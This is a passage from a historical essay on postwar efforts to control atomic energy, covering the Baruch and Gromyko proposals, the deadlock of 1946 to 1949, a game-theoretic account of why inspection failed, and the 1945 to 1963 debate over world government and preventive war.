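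Baruch wanted governments to agree on punishments in advance. He named five offences: possessing or using an atomic bomb, possessing or separating material suitable for one, seizing the Authority's property, wilfully obstructing its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. Punishment was to be immediate and certain, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a simple majority would decide. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the punishments he had in mind included atomic attack.

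They also think Baruch weakened the Authority by leaving uranium mining and refining to private industry. Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, describes a plan in which the Authority still owned the mines. Baruch had asked for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, which allows both readings. He was clearer that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working and the punishments were in place.

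Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch had three motives for the changes. He wanted to be the author of the plan, protect the United States if the Soviet Union cheated, and keep business in the atomic industry. They also cite the historian Shane Maddock, who thinks that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda. But Williams quotes Baruch as believing that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it", which suggests that Baruch expected the plan to succeed.

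### The Soviet reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a proposal to ban atomic weapons, the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (United Nations, 1946). Governments would promise never to make or use them. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (N.Z. Press Association) reported that governments would also have to destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six. Gromyko also proposed two committees, one to organise the exchange of scientific information and one to study how to prevent harmful uses. He told the Commission that the veto "should be retained in any circumstances".

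The Soviet draft provided for no inspectors and relied on trust to enforce its prohibition, like the French clause against gas bombs in 1932. When other delegates objected that each government would be punishing its own offenders, Gromyko replied that the Security Council could also impose sanctions. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that he added that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, since only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

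Only the United States had bombs to destroy, so the three-month deadline applied to it alone. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians doubt whether Moscow expected anyone to accept the draft. It was useful as propaganda, and the talks might reveal information about the American programme.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The Authority owns uranium and all dangerous plants | The Authority owns or manages dangerous activities | States keep their mines and plants |
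| Inspection | The Authority looks for secret plants and visits licensed reactors | Much the same | None; a committee studies the subject |
| Sanctions | Left open | Penalties fixed in advance | National laws, plus whatever the Security Council decides |
| Veto | Left open | None over punishment | Kept in full |
| Order of steps | Survey of ore first, bombs last, no dates | Survey of ore first, bombs once control works | Ban and destruction first, control afterwards |

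The veto was probably the least important point of dispute, though it attracted the most attention. Dean Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann both thought Baruch was wrong to concentrate on it, as did Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, whose criticisms of the plan became public in September 1946. Wallace pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to do whatever they thought necessary, including declaring war. A great power caught building bombs could block a resolution in the Security Council, but that would not protect it from an attack by the other great powers, and only the threat of war was likely to stop it. Baruch had emphasized the veto so much in public that he could not easily compromise on it.

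### Who would go first

Wallace's other criticism was more serious. He compared the negotiations to a card game in which the Soviet Union's only two cards were that the Americans did not know how far its atomic research had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. The United States had a stock of bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases around the world. Baruch wanted the survey of raw materials to come first. As Wallace put it, "after we have seen her cards we will decide whether we want to continue".

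The difficulty is easiest to see by supposing that each plan collapsed partway through.

Under Baruch's plan, the Authority's geologists would begin by mapping Soviet uranium. If the agreement then broke down, the United States would still have its bombs and the factories to make more, and its air force would know where the Soviet mines were. The Soviet Union would have learned some theory from the Americans, but it could not make the locations of its mines secret again.

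Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its bombs within three months. If the Soviet Union then refused any system of control, it would have lost nothing, because it had no bombs and no foreigner would have seen inside its laboratories. The Americans would still have had Oak Ridge and Hanford, so they could have built new bombs fairly quickly, but they would not have known whether they needed to.

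Either way, one government had to make a concession that its rival could accept without giving anything in return. Zaidi and Dafoe call the American right to stop after the survey a hidden veto, which Baruch kept while asking everyone else to give up theirs. Wallace overstated the case slightly, because the Americans would have released some knowledge early. He was still right about the larger point, because a country can replace a destroyed bomb but cannot make its mines secret again.

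Smaller, overlapping steps might have helped. In December 1945 State Department officials had drawn up a plan under which governments could start one stage before finishing the previous one. Byrnes took it to Moscow but left out key passages on stages, which upset Truman, and Byrnes had to put them back. An early halt to assembling bombs, which Bush and Groves had suggested, would have been a smaller sacrifice than most officials realised. In one plan of January 1946, military planners assumed that the air force had 196 bombs, when the whole country had about seven. Because of secrecy, hardly any of the Americans involved knew the size of the stockpile, and even Truman had no clear idea of it.

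The United States made no such gesture, and in July 1946, while the Commission was meeting, it exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini, in the Pacific. In its first detailed attack on the Baruch Plan, *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the Americans would be allowed to go on making bombs for most of the process. Truman dismissed Wallace in September, after Wallace publicly criticised his policy towards Moscow.

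### The vote of 30 December 1946

The Commission's scientists made more progress than its diplomats. In the autumn of 1946, its Scientific and Technical Committee reported that it knew of no scientific reason why control could not work. The committee avoided the question of whether governments would accept control.

Soviet documents published later show that the Soviet government changed its public position soon afterwards. The historian David Holloway describes them in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, wrote to Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, and Lavrentii Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb project. He complained that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and seemed to oppose all verification. He had his own doubts about an international authority, which he expected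 to be American in practice. But a little over two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary.

Molotov still attacked the Baruch Plan at the General Assembly on 29 October as a device for preserving the American monopoly. He warned that "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else, may be found on the other side". American officials had expected a milder speech, because he had sounded conciliatory when he arrived in New York. In November he cabled Stalin that the Americans were criticising Soviet proposals for leaving out international control, and suggested adding a call for special inspection bodies under the Security Council. Stalin agreed within two days. His only comment was that control of atomic energy should be permanent and kept apart from control of other arms, which would be temporary.

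The cables show that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely, but Holloway warns in his Wilson Center article that this does not mean they thought an agreement was possible, or even wanted one. They took up inspection after an adviser told them that opposing it looked bad, and Molotov raised it again in response to American criticism. This fits an effort to strengthen their public case at least as well as it fits a real change in policy.

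On 5 December Baruch proposed findings for the Commission to include in its report. The Wilson Center (1946) has published the text as Gromyko telegraphed it to Moscow. In reply to the Soviet draft of June, Baruch accepted that outlawing atomic weapons was essential to any system, but argued that a ban alone could neither keep atomic energy peaceful nor protect countries that obeyed it from those that did not.

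The Commission voted on 30 December. Gromyko opened the meeting by asking it to set the report aside and go through Baruch's proposals one by one. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home his three objections:

1. The report did not clearly place the control system under the Security Council.
2. Its proposals on the veto would amount to rewriting the UN Charter.
3. A decision to prohibit atomic weapons ought to come first.

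The Australians complained that he wanted to throw away six months of work and return to the position at the end of June. Poland's delegate tried to delay, and after lunch the Americans pressed for a vote. Ten members approved the report, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

Later accounts disagree about where and when the vote took place. Zaidi and Dafoe's historical overview places it in the Security Council, and Williams dates it to 31 December. The Australian cable, sent the same evening, places it in the Atomic Energy Commission on the 30th, as does Kihss (1946), *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, a report in the next morning's *New York Herald Tribune*. These two sources are better evidence because they were written within hours of the vote. The venue matters because the Soviet Union had no veto in the Commission. Its abstention blocked nothing there, but everyone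 knew it could block the plan in the Council.

### From stalemate to the Soviet bomb

Baruch resigned a few days later. The Security Council did not settle anything and sent the question back to the Commission in March 1947.

On 11 June 1947 Gromyko finally offered details on inspection. An international control commission would periodically visit mines and plants that produced atomic materials, check their accounts, and carry out special investigations of suspected violations. States would keep their mines and plants. The inspectors could make recommendations to governments and to the Security Council, where the veto would still apply.

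The Soviet position had changed considerably on paper since the draft of June 1946, but the government now proposed the system of inspected national plants that Lilienthal's board had rejected. The Western governments would not accept that system, and the Commission's second report, in September, did not end the deadlock.

By May 1948 the Commission had reported a stalemate, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress. The Americans proposed suspending its work. In the UN Security Council, Dmitry Manuilsky, the delegate of the Ukrainian Soviet republic, accused the Americans of trying to wreck the General Assembly's resolutions against atomic weapons. The Soviet Union vetoed a resolution to approve the Commission's reports.

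The General Assembly had no veto, and on 4 November 1948 it approved the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6. But it could only make recommendations, so the vote brought the plan no nearer to taking effect. The Soviet government had by then offered to bring a ban and a control treaty into force at the same time. That might have eased the staging problem, but it did not settle the dispute over who would own the plants. Negotiators also discussed quotas for atomic production, but a draft instruction to Soviet diplomats from November 1948 treated quotas as useless unless governments also prohibited the weapons.

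The Assembly asked the five permanent members of the Security Council and Canada to keep looking for a basis for agreement. They were still consulting when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, on 29 August 1949. Truman announced it on 23 September, to the surprise of most American intelligence and military planners. In October the Western members of the group declared that they put world security ahead of national sovereignty and that the Soviet Union did the opposite. The talks stopped in November.

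### How much openness a deal needs

The negotiators argued about inspection for three and a half years without finding a version that both sides could accept. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes such failures to a "transparency–security trade-off". Inspection has to be open enough to reveal cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the inspected state becomes easier to attack.

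Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation for the failure of arms control, fear of cheating, is incomplete. A state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in, and fear of cheating doesn't explain why states refuse. They show that if openness carried no danger, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

Their model has one state that could arm in secret and another that monitors it. Ignoring the small discount they apply to later gains and losses, the first state will keep the agreement if

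[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that secret work produces a weapon in a given period, G is how much better off the monitored state would be with the weapon than if it were caught, and k is the cost of the work. On the left, S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and so the most that the monitoring state can offer for good behaviour and later withdraw. The monitored state loses this reward if its work succeeds, because everyone then learns of the weapon. If the work has not yet succeeded, monitors detect it with probability τ, which rises with openness, and the state loses the reward if they do.

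Here is an example with invented numbers. If λ is 0.1, G is 70, k is 0.6 and S is 10, the temptation is 0.1 × 70 − 0.6, or 6.4. The expected loss from cheating is 1 + 9τ, which equals 6.4 when τ is 0.6. Monitors therefore need at least a 60 per cent chance of detecting secret work in each period.

Now suppose that the monitoring state also learns where the other's bases and factories are, and that above an openness level of 0.4 it would do better to use this knowledge in an attack or an arms race than to keep the agreement. Detection requires a level of at least 0.6, so no deal is possible. If G were 43 instead of 70, detection would require only 0.3, and any level between 0.3 and 0.4 would satisfy both governments.

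The problem was severe in 1946 partly because G was very large. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs change the balance of power less when states are allowed a hundred. All three plans aimed to leave national governments with none, at a time when a handful of bombs would have matched the whole American stockpile.

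The level of openness that either country could safely accept was also low. Inspection exposes more in a closed country, where the government hides much more than its weapons. Foreign inspectors could have found Soviet facilities for American bombers to target, and Stalin opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil. The Americans had secrets of their own, including how few bombs they had and their effort to buy up the world's best uranium. A 1951 CIA report stated that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviet Union less able to hide things but would also reveal more about the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme in 1946 that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

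Coe and Vaynman note that reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow, whereas a state could assemble bombs at almost any military base. By focusing international ownership on mines and plants, Lilienthal's board reduced the monitoring needed. But its plan would have put foreign staff permanently inside Soviet industry and sent geologists across the country, so the Soviet Union would have had to expose more.

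A trade-off is easy to call severe after talks have failed, so Coe and Vaynman's theory is more convincing because they also describe a case where the trade-off eased and a deal followed. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections at any time and place to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. Negotiators later settled on narrower ones, with a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of others. Soviet leaders had meanwhile come to believe that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

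### Why the talks failed

Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. This is the strongest evidence that no American plan could have succeeded, although Gromyko was recalling, in old age, a leader who confided in few people. He explained that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons", so his testimony is evidence of American as well as Soviet unwillingness to give up the bomb.

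Williams gives roughly equal weight to the Soviet and American sides. He overstates how close Stalin was to having a bomb in 1946, when Soviet engineers were still struggling to build their first experimental reactor. His account of Washington is better supported. American officials increasingly believed that they could keep their atomic monopoly for a long time, and Groves compared Soviet industry with an oxcart and American industry with an automobile. With the army shrinking, officials also saw the bomb as the best protection for Western Europe and as useful in diplomacy.

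Baruch's insistence on ending the veto is a weaker explanation. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, writes that the Soviet government was cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan but immediately rejected Baruch's version, which suggests that his changes made agreement less likely. They also gave Gromyko something easy to attack. But in June 1947, when the Soviet Union made its most detailed offer, it still refused international ownership, which was also central to the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. Removing Baruch's clauses would not have resolved that disagreement.

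Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union worsened throughout. The two countries had quarrelled over Poland, Romania and Germany, and in March 1946 the Soviet Union missed a deadline to withdraw its troops from Iran. News of a Soviet spy ring broke at about the same time. Historians disagree about how much the spying affected American policy. Some think it badly damaged trust, while Gregg Herken, whose history of the period Zaidi and Dafoe rely on most, thinks it had less effect. Distrust explains why each side was so keen for the other to act first, but that distrust was partly about the bomb itself.

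Zaidi and Dafoe also show that American policy was muddled. Nobody was clearly in charge of it in 1945, and Vannevar Bush complained that he had never taken part in anything "so completely unorganized or so irregular". Atomic scientists, who might have examined the Baruch Plan more critically, were busy fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy at home. Wu faults the government for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union required. Robert Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the explanation for the failure, but he also blamed Washington for working through the United Nations instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly.

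Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was overdetermined, meaning that there were more causes than it needed, so that removing one would probably not have changed the result. Better policymaking would not have been enough, in their view. They list circumstances that might have been:

- The Soviet Union accepts a junior place in the world, perhaps under new leaders. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945.
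- The two countries have fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia.
- They are equal in both conventional and nuclear arms, so that a balanced bargain is easier to find.
- Their leaders worry far more about an arms race and look much further ahead.
- The United States stops the Soviet programme by force or threats, as some Americans and Britons wanted.

Each of these would have required very different circumstances in 1946, and the last would have produced control by one country. But Zaidi and Dafoe may be a little too confident. They acknowledge that a single episode is thin evidence, that a large enough shock could have changed the outcome, and that much less is known about Soviet decisions than American ones. They also think Roosevelt would probably have handled the matter differently from Truman, but the note Roosevelt signed with Churchill in 1944 gives little reason to think he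 would have been more generous.

Later research gives some support to the idea about Stalin's successors. In a 2026 book, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control between enemies possible. Stalin died in March 1953, when both countries already had the bomb.

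In 1946 the world's few atomic bombs would have been easy to destroy, but the United States had all of them. By 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting strategic arms, the two were nuclear equals. Each had thousands of warheads, and each had satellites that could count the other's missile silos. Neither was proposing to put its nuclear plants under international ownership.

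## The dispute over world government, 1945–1963

The Atomic Development Authority would have let every country keep its armed forces. Many people in 1945 thought this made it too weak. They argued that countries that could still go to war would eventually do so, and would then build atomic bombs whatever they had promised. They wanted a world government that would take away countries' means of making war.

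### From the bomb to the world state

Their argument has four premises:

1. Many countries will be able to build the bomb. The Nation's *Atom Bomb*, published in 1945, predicted that any country equipped for research and modern production would soon manage it. In a survey that September, 90 per cent of Americans thought their country could not keep the secret for long, according to Zaidi and Dafoe.
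2. There is no defence against it. Truman, Attlee and Mackenzie King said the same in their Agreed Declaration of November 1945.
3. Sovereign states will sooner or later fight. Albert Einstein put it most flatly, in a passage from PeaceVoice's *Einstein’s Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*: "As long as there are sovereign nations possessing great power, war is inevitable."
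4. Only an authority above them can reliably stop them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell told BBC listeners in March 1947 that war was certain to recur while the world had no central government, as the press report *Britain Would Be Battleground in Atom Warfare* records.

The claims about technology were new, but those about politics were centuries old. The bomb did not make the political claims any truer, but it made their truth matter more, because a war that countries could once have survived might now destroy them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later extended this reasoning to other technologies in his vulnerable world hypothesis.

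### One world or one agency

*One World or None* (Masters and Way, 1946) was a cheap paperback of about 80 pages that collected essays on the bomb. The new Federation of American Scientists organised the book, which sold more than 100,000 copies. The contributors agreed less than the title suggests. They included Niels Bohr, who had proposed in wartime memoranda to let governments keep their own plants under supervision, and General H. H. Arnold, the wartime commander of the American air forces. Einstein did take the title literally, and in his essay he called for a "supranational organization" that would make it impossible for any country to wage war.

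Time's *Einstein on Politics* reported Einstein's 1945 plan for starting a world government. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain would found it and hand over all their military strength to it. Since the Soviet Union did not have the secret of the bomb, the other two would invite it to write the first draft of the constitution. Einstein saw no hope in small steps, because the Americans would meanwhile keep the bomb secret without a reason that convinced anyone else.

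By 1947 he was ready to begin without the Soviet Union if necessary. He also wanted to deny members the right to leave. In an article quoted in The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008), he admitted that this created a risk of civil war. The admission matters for the fourth premise because the United States had a federal government in 1861, and it did not prevent the American Civil War.

The World Federalists turned the idea into a movement. In February 1947 several American groups merged to form the United World Federalists, who wanted the United Nations to become a federation with limited powers and laws that bound individuals as well as governments. If a country was caught making bombs, a federation could in principle arrest the factory manager, while a league could only put pressure on the whole country. In 1949 more than a hundred members of the House of Representatives sponsored a resolution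 that would have made world federation an aim of American foreign policy. Congress did not adopt it, and the movement shrank after the Korean War began in 1950, when opponents were also questioning its members' loyalty.

The atomic scientists' movement campaigned for the narrower goal of international control of atomic energy, and Robert Oppenheimer put many of its ideas into the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The United Nations Association also wanted to work through the existing United Nations. Zaidi (2021), in *A Battle for Atomic Internationalism*, treats these groups and the World Federalists as rivals that tried to win over the public and the government and adjusted their proposals in response to one another.

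The federalists could point out that an atomic agency did not address their third premise. Two countries fighting with ordinary weapons would each have a strong reason to seize the agency's plants. The scientists could answer that governments might accept an agency within a few years, which nobody could say of a world state.

Neither group had the public firmly behind it. In polls from October 1945 that Zaidi and Dafoe cite, only 17 per cent of Americans supported control through the Security Council, while 67 per cent wanted the least demanding form of control, an unverified agreement among the leading countries never to use atomic bombs in war. Scientists' support weakened after the spy scare of February 1946, as rumours spread that a congressional committee would investigate staff at Oak Ridge. By mid-1947 Oppenheimer was asking the American delegate to pull out of the negotiations.

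### Clark and Sohn's charter

Grenville Clark, a New York lawyer, and Louis Sohn, a professor of international law at Harvard, worked out the most detailed design for a limited world government. Their *World Peace through World Law* (1958) rewrote the UN Charter article by article.

Under Clark and Sohn's plan, all countries would disarm completely over about ten years, in step with one another, keeping only police for internal order. A United Nations inspection service would check each stage, and a United Nations Peace Force of between 200,000 and 600,000 full-time soldiers would grow as national forces shrank. The plan would abolish the veto and give countries votes in the General Assembly according to population, with a ceiling of 30 for the largest, so China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States would have equal votes. The reformed United Nations could make laws only to prevent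 war, and its members would keep all other powers.

The plan answers several complaints about the Baruch Plan. Everyone would give up weapons at the same time, so no single country would keep bombs until the end. But like Philip Noel Baker's air police in 1934, the Peace Force could be small only because everyone else would have disarmed, and either superpower could have defeated it on the day it was founded.

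The two superpowers did endorse a similar goal. In September 1961 American and Soviet negotiators published a joint statement of principles for general and complete disarmament, including a United Nations peace force. But they could not agree on inspection. At every stage, the Americans wanted to check the weapons each side kept as well as those it destroyed, and the Soviet negotiator called this espionage. The transparency–security trade-off had arisen again, although the plan's stages were much fairer than those in Baruch's.

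### Brodie and retaliation

Bernard Brodie, a strategist at Yale, accepted that many countries might get the bomb and that none could defend itself, but he denied that war had to follow. In *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) complained that supporters of world government argued for it on an "or else" basis that left no room to ask whether it was feasible.

Oppenheimer had called the bomb a weapon for aggressors, with surprise and terror built into it. Brodie replied that this was true only if the aggressor did not need to fear retaliation. A government that destroyed its enemy's cities and lost its own a few hours or days later would have gained nothing worth having. A good chance of retaliation, or a belief in one, would be enough to deter an attack, and it would matter little which country had more bombs. So the first task of American policy was to ensure that the country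 could strike back after an attack. Brodie wrote that the military establishment had so far existed mainly to win wars, but that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

Brodie also used the idea to argue against disarmament. If countries gave up their bombs but one secretly kept or built some, no other country could retaliate against it, and he thought few situations could be more disastrous. He therefore wanted any ban on production to have safeguards that were practically 100 per cent effective, a standard that no proposal of the 1940s came close to meeting.

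Arms Control Wonk (2014), a blog by specialists, judges that nobody in 1946 saw the nuclear future more clearly than Brodie, though he made some wrong predictions. Brodie did not claim that deterrence would always work. He expected that irresponsible or desperate men might again rule powerful countries, and he hoped at least to convince their generals that aggression would bring serious losses.

That concession leaves room for the federalists' claim that war would come sooner or later, because a small risk becomes a large one if it lasts long enough. If the chance of nuclear war is *p* in each year, the chance of avoiding it for *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 per cent, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for the 77 years since the first Soviet test is about 46 per cent, so its absence to date would not be very surprising. Over 500 years, the chance of avoiding it falls to less than 1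 per cent.

If the annual risk of nuclear war were 5 per cent, the world would have had only about a 2 per cent chance of avoiding it so far, so the long peace between nuclear powers is good evidence against a risk that high. It is weak evidence on whether the risk is 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. The formula also assumes a constant risk, but governments can lower it. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding war for five centuries rises to about 61 per cent. Brodie's argument refutes the claim that nuclear war was imminent without a world government, but not the claim that deterrence is unreliable in the long run.

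### Community before government

Reinhold Niebuhr, a Protestant theologian who wrote widely on foreign policy, attacked the fourth premise in his March 1946 essay "The Myth of World Government". He rejected the world federalists' belief that peoples could create a government by signing a contract. In passages quoted in Lovin's *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal*, he argued that communities had always had "a long history of organic cohesion" before they consciously began to change their constitutions. Americans and Russians had no such shared history. He also noted that much of the enthusiasm for world government was "explicitly anti-Russian".

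Niebuhr did not reject all international authority. In the same essay, he mentioned the possibility of handing knowledge of the bomb to "some kind of world judicatory". Controlling one technology required less common feeling than a world state would, but the talks of 1946 showed that it still required more than existed at the time.

Some church leaders hoped to build world government and world community together. In *World Government vs. World Community*, first published in April 1946, Fagley (2021) described a higher sovereignty and a shared moral life as twin long-term aims. Federalists also liked to cite the American states, which were quarrelling in 1787 and became more of a nation after they formed a common government. But those states already shared a language and a legal tradition, and had recently fought a war on the same side, which weakens the example.

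Hans Morgenthau, the leading American theorist of power politics, agreed with the federalists that permanent peace required a world state. But according to Speer's (1968) summary, he thought a world state required a world community, which could not exist until statesmen had reduced tensions through patient diplomacy. Readers have found it odd that a realist, who thought that states pursue power and interest above all, should believe peace required a world state. According to the book review *Echoes of a Forgotten Past*, Speer attributed this to "theoretical confusion".

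Morgenthau's three claims are consistent, but the last weakens the first, because if diplomacy could bring rivals close enough to share a government, they might no longer need one. In 1957 the political scientist Karl Deutsch and his colleagues described groups of countries, such as the United States and Canada, that had stopped preparing for war with each other while remaining independent. Such cases show that sovereign neighbours do not inevitably go to war, but they offered the United States and the Soviet Union little immediate reassurance.

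### Who would control the world government?

A world government strong enough to disarm the United States or the Soviet Union would be stronger than either, and if it became tyrannical, its citizens would have nowhere to flee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* traces this fear back to Immanuel Kant and cites Kenneth Waltz's warning that resistance to such a government might bring endless civil wars. Another objection is that a world government would gradually make the world's cultures alike.

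Einstein said he feared tyranny from a world government but feared another war more. Clark and Sohn relied on a short list of powers and a written constitution to prevent tyranny. Constitutions have restrained many governments, but usually with the help of rival parties, armed forces that obey the law and, as a last resort, other countries. A world state would have no other countries to restrain it, and its army would have no equal.

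Daniel Deudney, an American political scientist, proposes a way to avoid the choice in *Bounding Power* (2007). He agrees with the federalists that nuclear-armed states are too dangerous to leave unrestrained, but he is equally worried about putting the weapons under one authority. He argues that nuclear weapons have already concentrated power inside states, since a president may have only minutes to decide whether to go to war. He calls his alternative negarchy, an order in which the parties restrain one another without a ruler above them. His main example is the early American union, where the federal government was weak and the states kept their own militias.

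For nuclear weapons, this means arms control that goes well beyond equal numbers. Governments would cut their arsenals heavily and make the remaining weapons slow to use, so that no leader could start a war quickly and alone. Each country could still retaliate eventually, which reduces the reward for cheating. But a government can leave the agreement. The United States withdrew from the 1987 missile treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking it, and no higher authority could make either country comply. Deudney would accept less reliable restraints in exchange for safety from tyranny. That seems reasonable if the restraints last for decades, but not if they lapse whenever relations turn bad, since that is when they matter most.

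### Threatening war to prevent war

Some supporters of world government thought that persuasion was too slow. Russell, who had gone to prison in 1918 over his opposition to the First World War, wanted the United States to lead a confederation and press the Soviet Union to join while the Americans still had the only bombs. In an article of October 1945 he listed the conditions under which such a confederation could justly go to war:

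- A state refuses to join and nobody can persuade it peacefully.
- The confederation can win without completely exhausting itself.
- The world government is democratic.
- The purpose is a system that makes later wars less likely.

He wrote that if the Soviet Union still refused after time to consider, these conditions would be met, and a pretext for war "would not be difficult to find".

Scholars have argued for decades over whether this amounts to advocating preventive war, an attack on a country before it becomes dangerous. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes calling for war unconditionally from threatening war unless the other side accepts international control. He finds that Russell only made the threat, and that until 1947 Russell said publicly that he expected it to work. In September 1945 Russell told a friend that he "should not dream of advocating"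 an American war to set up a world empire. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, prefers to call his policy a "conditional threat of war". Perkins later replied that he cared little about the label as long as readers understood the policy.

The label matters less than what Russell would have done if the threat had failed. In December 1947 he suggested telling the Soviet government, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". In May 1948, after the communist coup in Czechoslovakia, he still endorsed the threat but wrote privately, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war." In a 1959 television interview he accepted the implication, saying that nobody can threaten unless prepared to have the bluff called. Bone's *Two Letters Preventive War 1950–51* records that in November 1950 Cambridge University's Labour Club voted 28 to 8 that his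 views were incompatible with being its president.

Others held views similar to Russell's. In July 1945 Henry Stimson argued for a time that the United States should make the Soviet Union liberalise before co-operating with it on the bomb. General Groves told Congress in January 1946 that there were only two choices, an enforceable world agreement or "exclusive supremacy" for the Americans and their dependable allies. Burnham (1947) titled one chapter of *The Struggle for the World* "World government or world empire?" Perkins also cites secret Pentagon plans for surprise nuclear attacks, though military staffs plan for many wars that nobody has decided to fight. Zaidi and Dafoe find that officials never fully explored an "atomic league" against the Soviet Union, partly because the public disliked preventive war. But in a 1947 poll, a majority said they were willing to start an atomic war.

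A threat of this kind had to be believable, and it had to come before the Soviet Union had a bomb, which left four years. At the end of 1946 the United States had only a handful of bombs and no bases equipped to load them. Russell wrote in 1945 that the confederation could end any war quickly with "a few atomic bombs", but Perkins accepts the criticism that Russell was wrong about how easily the Americans could win. During such a war, the Red Army would have been free to advance into Western Europe.

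If the threat had succeeded, the winners would also have had to keep repeating it. The knowledge of how to build a bomb would have survived a Soviet surrender, so someone would have had to inspect the Soviet Union and every other industrial country for as long as the monopoly was to last. Russell recognized this in November 1948, when he said that the Western alliance must "impose itself upon the whole world" and stay uniquely powerful until the world had learned better, though he did not say when that would be.

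Einstein shared Russell's goal but rejected his method. He would have invited the Soviet Union to join and, if it refused, gone ahead without it, making no threats and leaving it free to join later. He thought another world war would also lead to a world government, but one controlled by the victor. His plan offered no solution if the Soviet Union stayed out and built bombs. Russell's plan did, but it required either the war that world government was supposed to prevent or an empty threat that the Soviet Union did not test.

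### Lilienthal changes his mind

In February 1963, four months after the Cuban missile crisis, David Lilienthal gave a series of lectures at Princeton about the bomb. Lilienthal, who had led the board of consultants in 1946, said that he and his colleagues had been following a myth. They had felt that a weapon so enormous and so new needed an equally sweeping remedy. He said this "obsession" had driven them to look for a "Grand Solution" and had made separate difficulties of military policy, diplomacy and human relations look like a single problem called the Atom. He published the lectures in *Change, Hope and the Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1963), with a chapter entitled "The Solution Fallacy".

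Lilienthal had lost patience with predictions of destruction by 1950. The Harvard Crimson's *Lilienthal Calls for Optimism, Hits Fear in Speech on Atomic Energy* reports that he told an audience of about 1,800 in Boston that year that he wanted "no part in the Cult of Doom". By 1963 he put his hopes in gradual change. Kirkus Reviews' *Change, Hope and the Bomb* summarizes his argument that the Soviet people were on the verge of prosperity and would not want to endanger it.

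Edward Teller had pushed harder than any other physicist for the hydrogen bomb, which Lilienthal had opposed, but he had reached a similar view of method. In *The Legacy of Hiroshima*, Teller (1962) called the multitude of sovereign governments the chief obstacle to peace, but said that offering a blueprint was futile because nobody could solve the problem "at one stroke".

Zaidi thinks Lilienthal was unfair to his younger self and his contemporaries, whose proposals had been more varied than he remembered. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report left part of the field to states and firms, but it was still a grand solution in one important respect, because its parts were of little use separately. For example, an international body that owned only half the world's uranium could not have controlled atomic energy.

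Events soon gave Lilienthal's view some support. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link for crises, and in August they signed a treaty with Britain against nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The partial ban was possible because it covered only tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

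The bomb spread more slowly than almost anyone had expected. In March 1963 President Kennedy spoke of a world in the 1970s with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries. In 2026 there are nine. The first premise of 1945 was right that many countries would be able to build the weapon, but it was wrong about what their governments would do, since many that could have built it chose not to. They did so without a world state, under a mixture of alliances, treaties, inspections and pressure that nobody had designed as a whole.

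Events have given less support to Lilienthal's confidence in gradual change. The Soviet Union did change, and broke up in 1991 without a nuclear war, but its weapons passed to Russia. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026.

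## From international ownership to inspection of national plants, 1953 to the present

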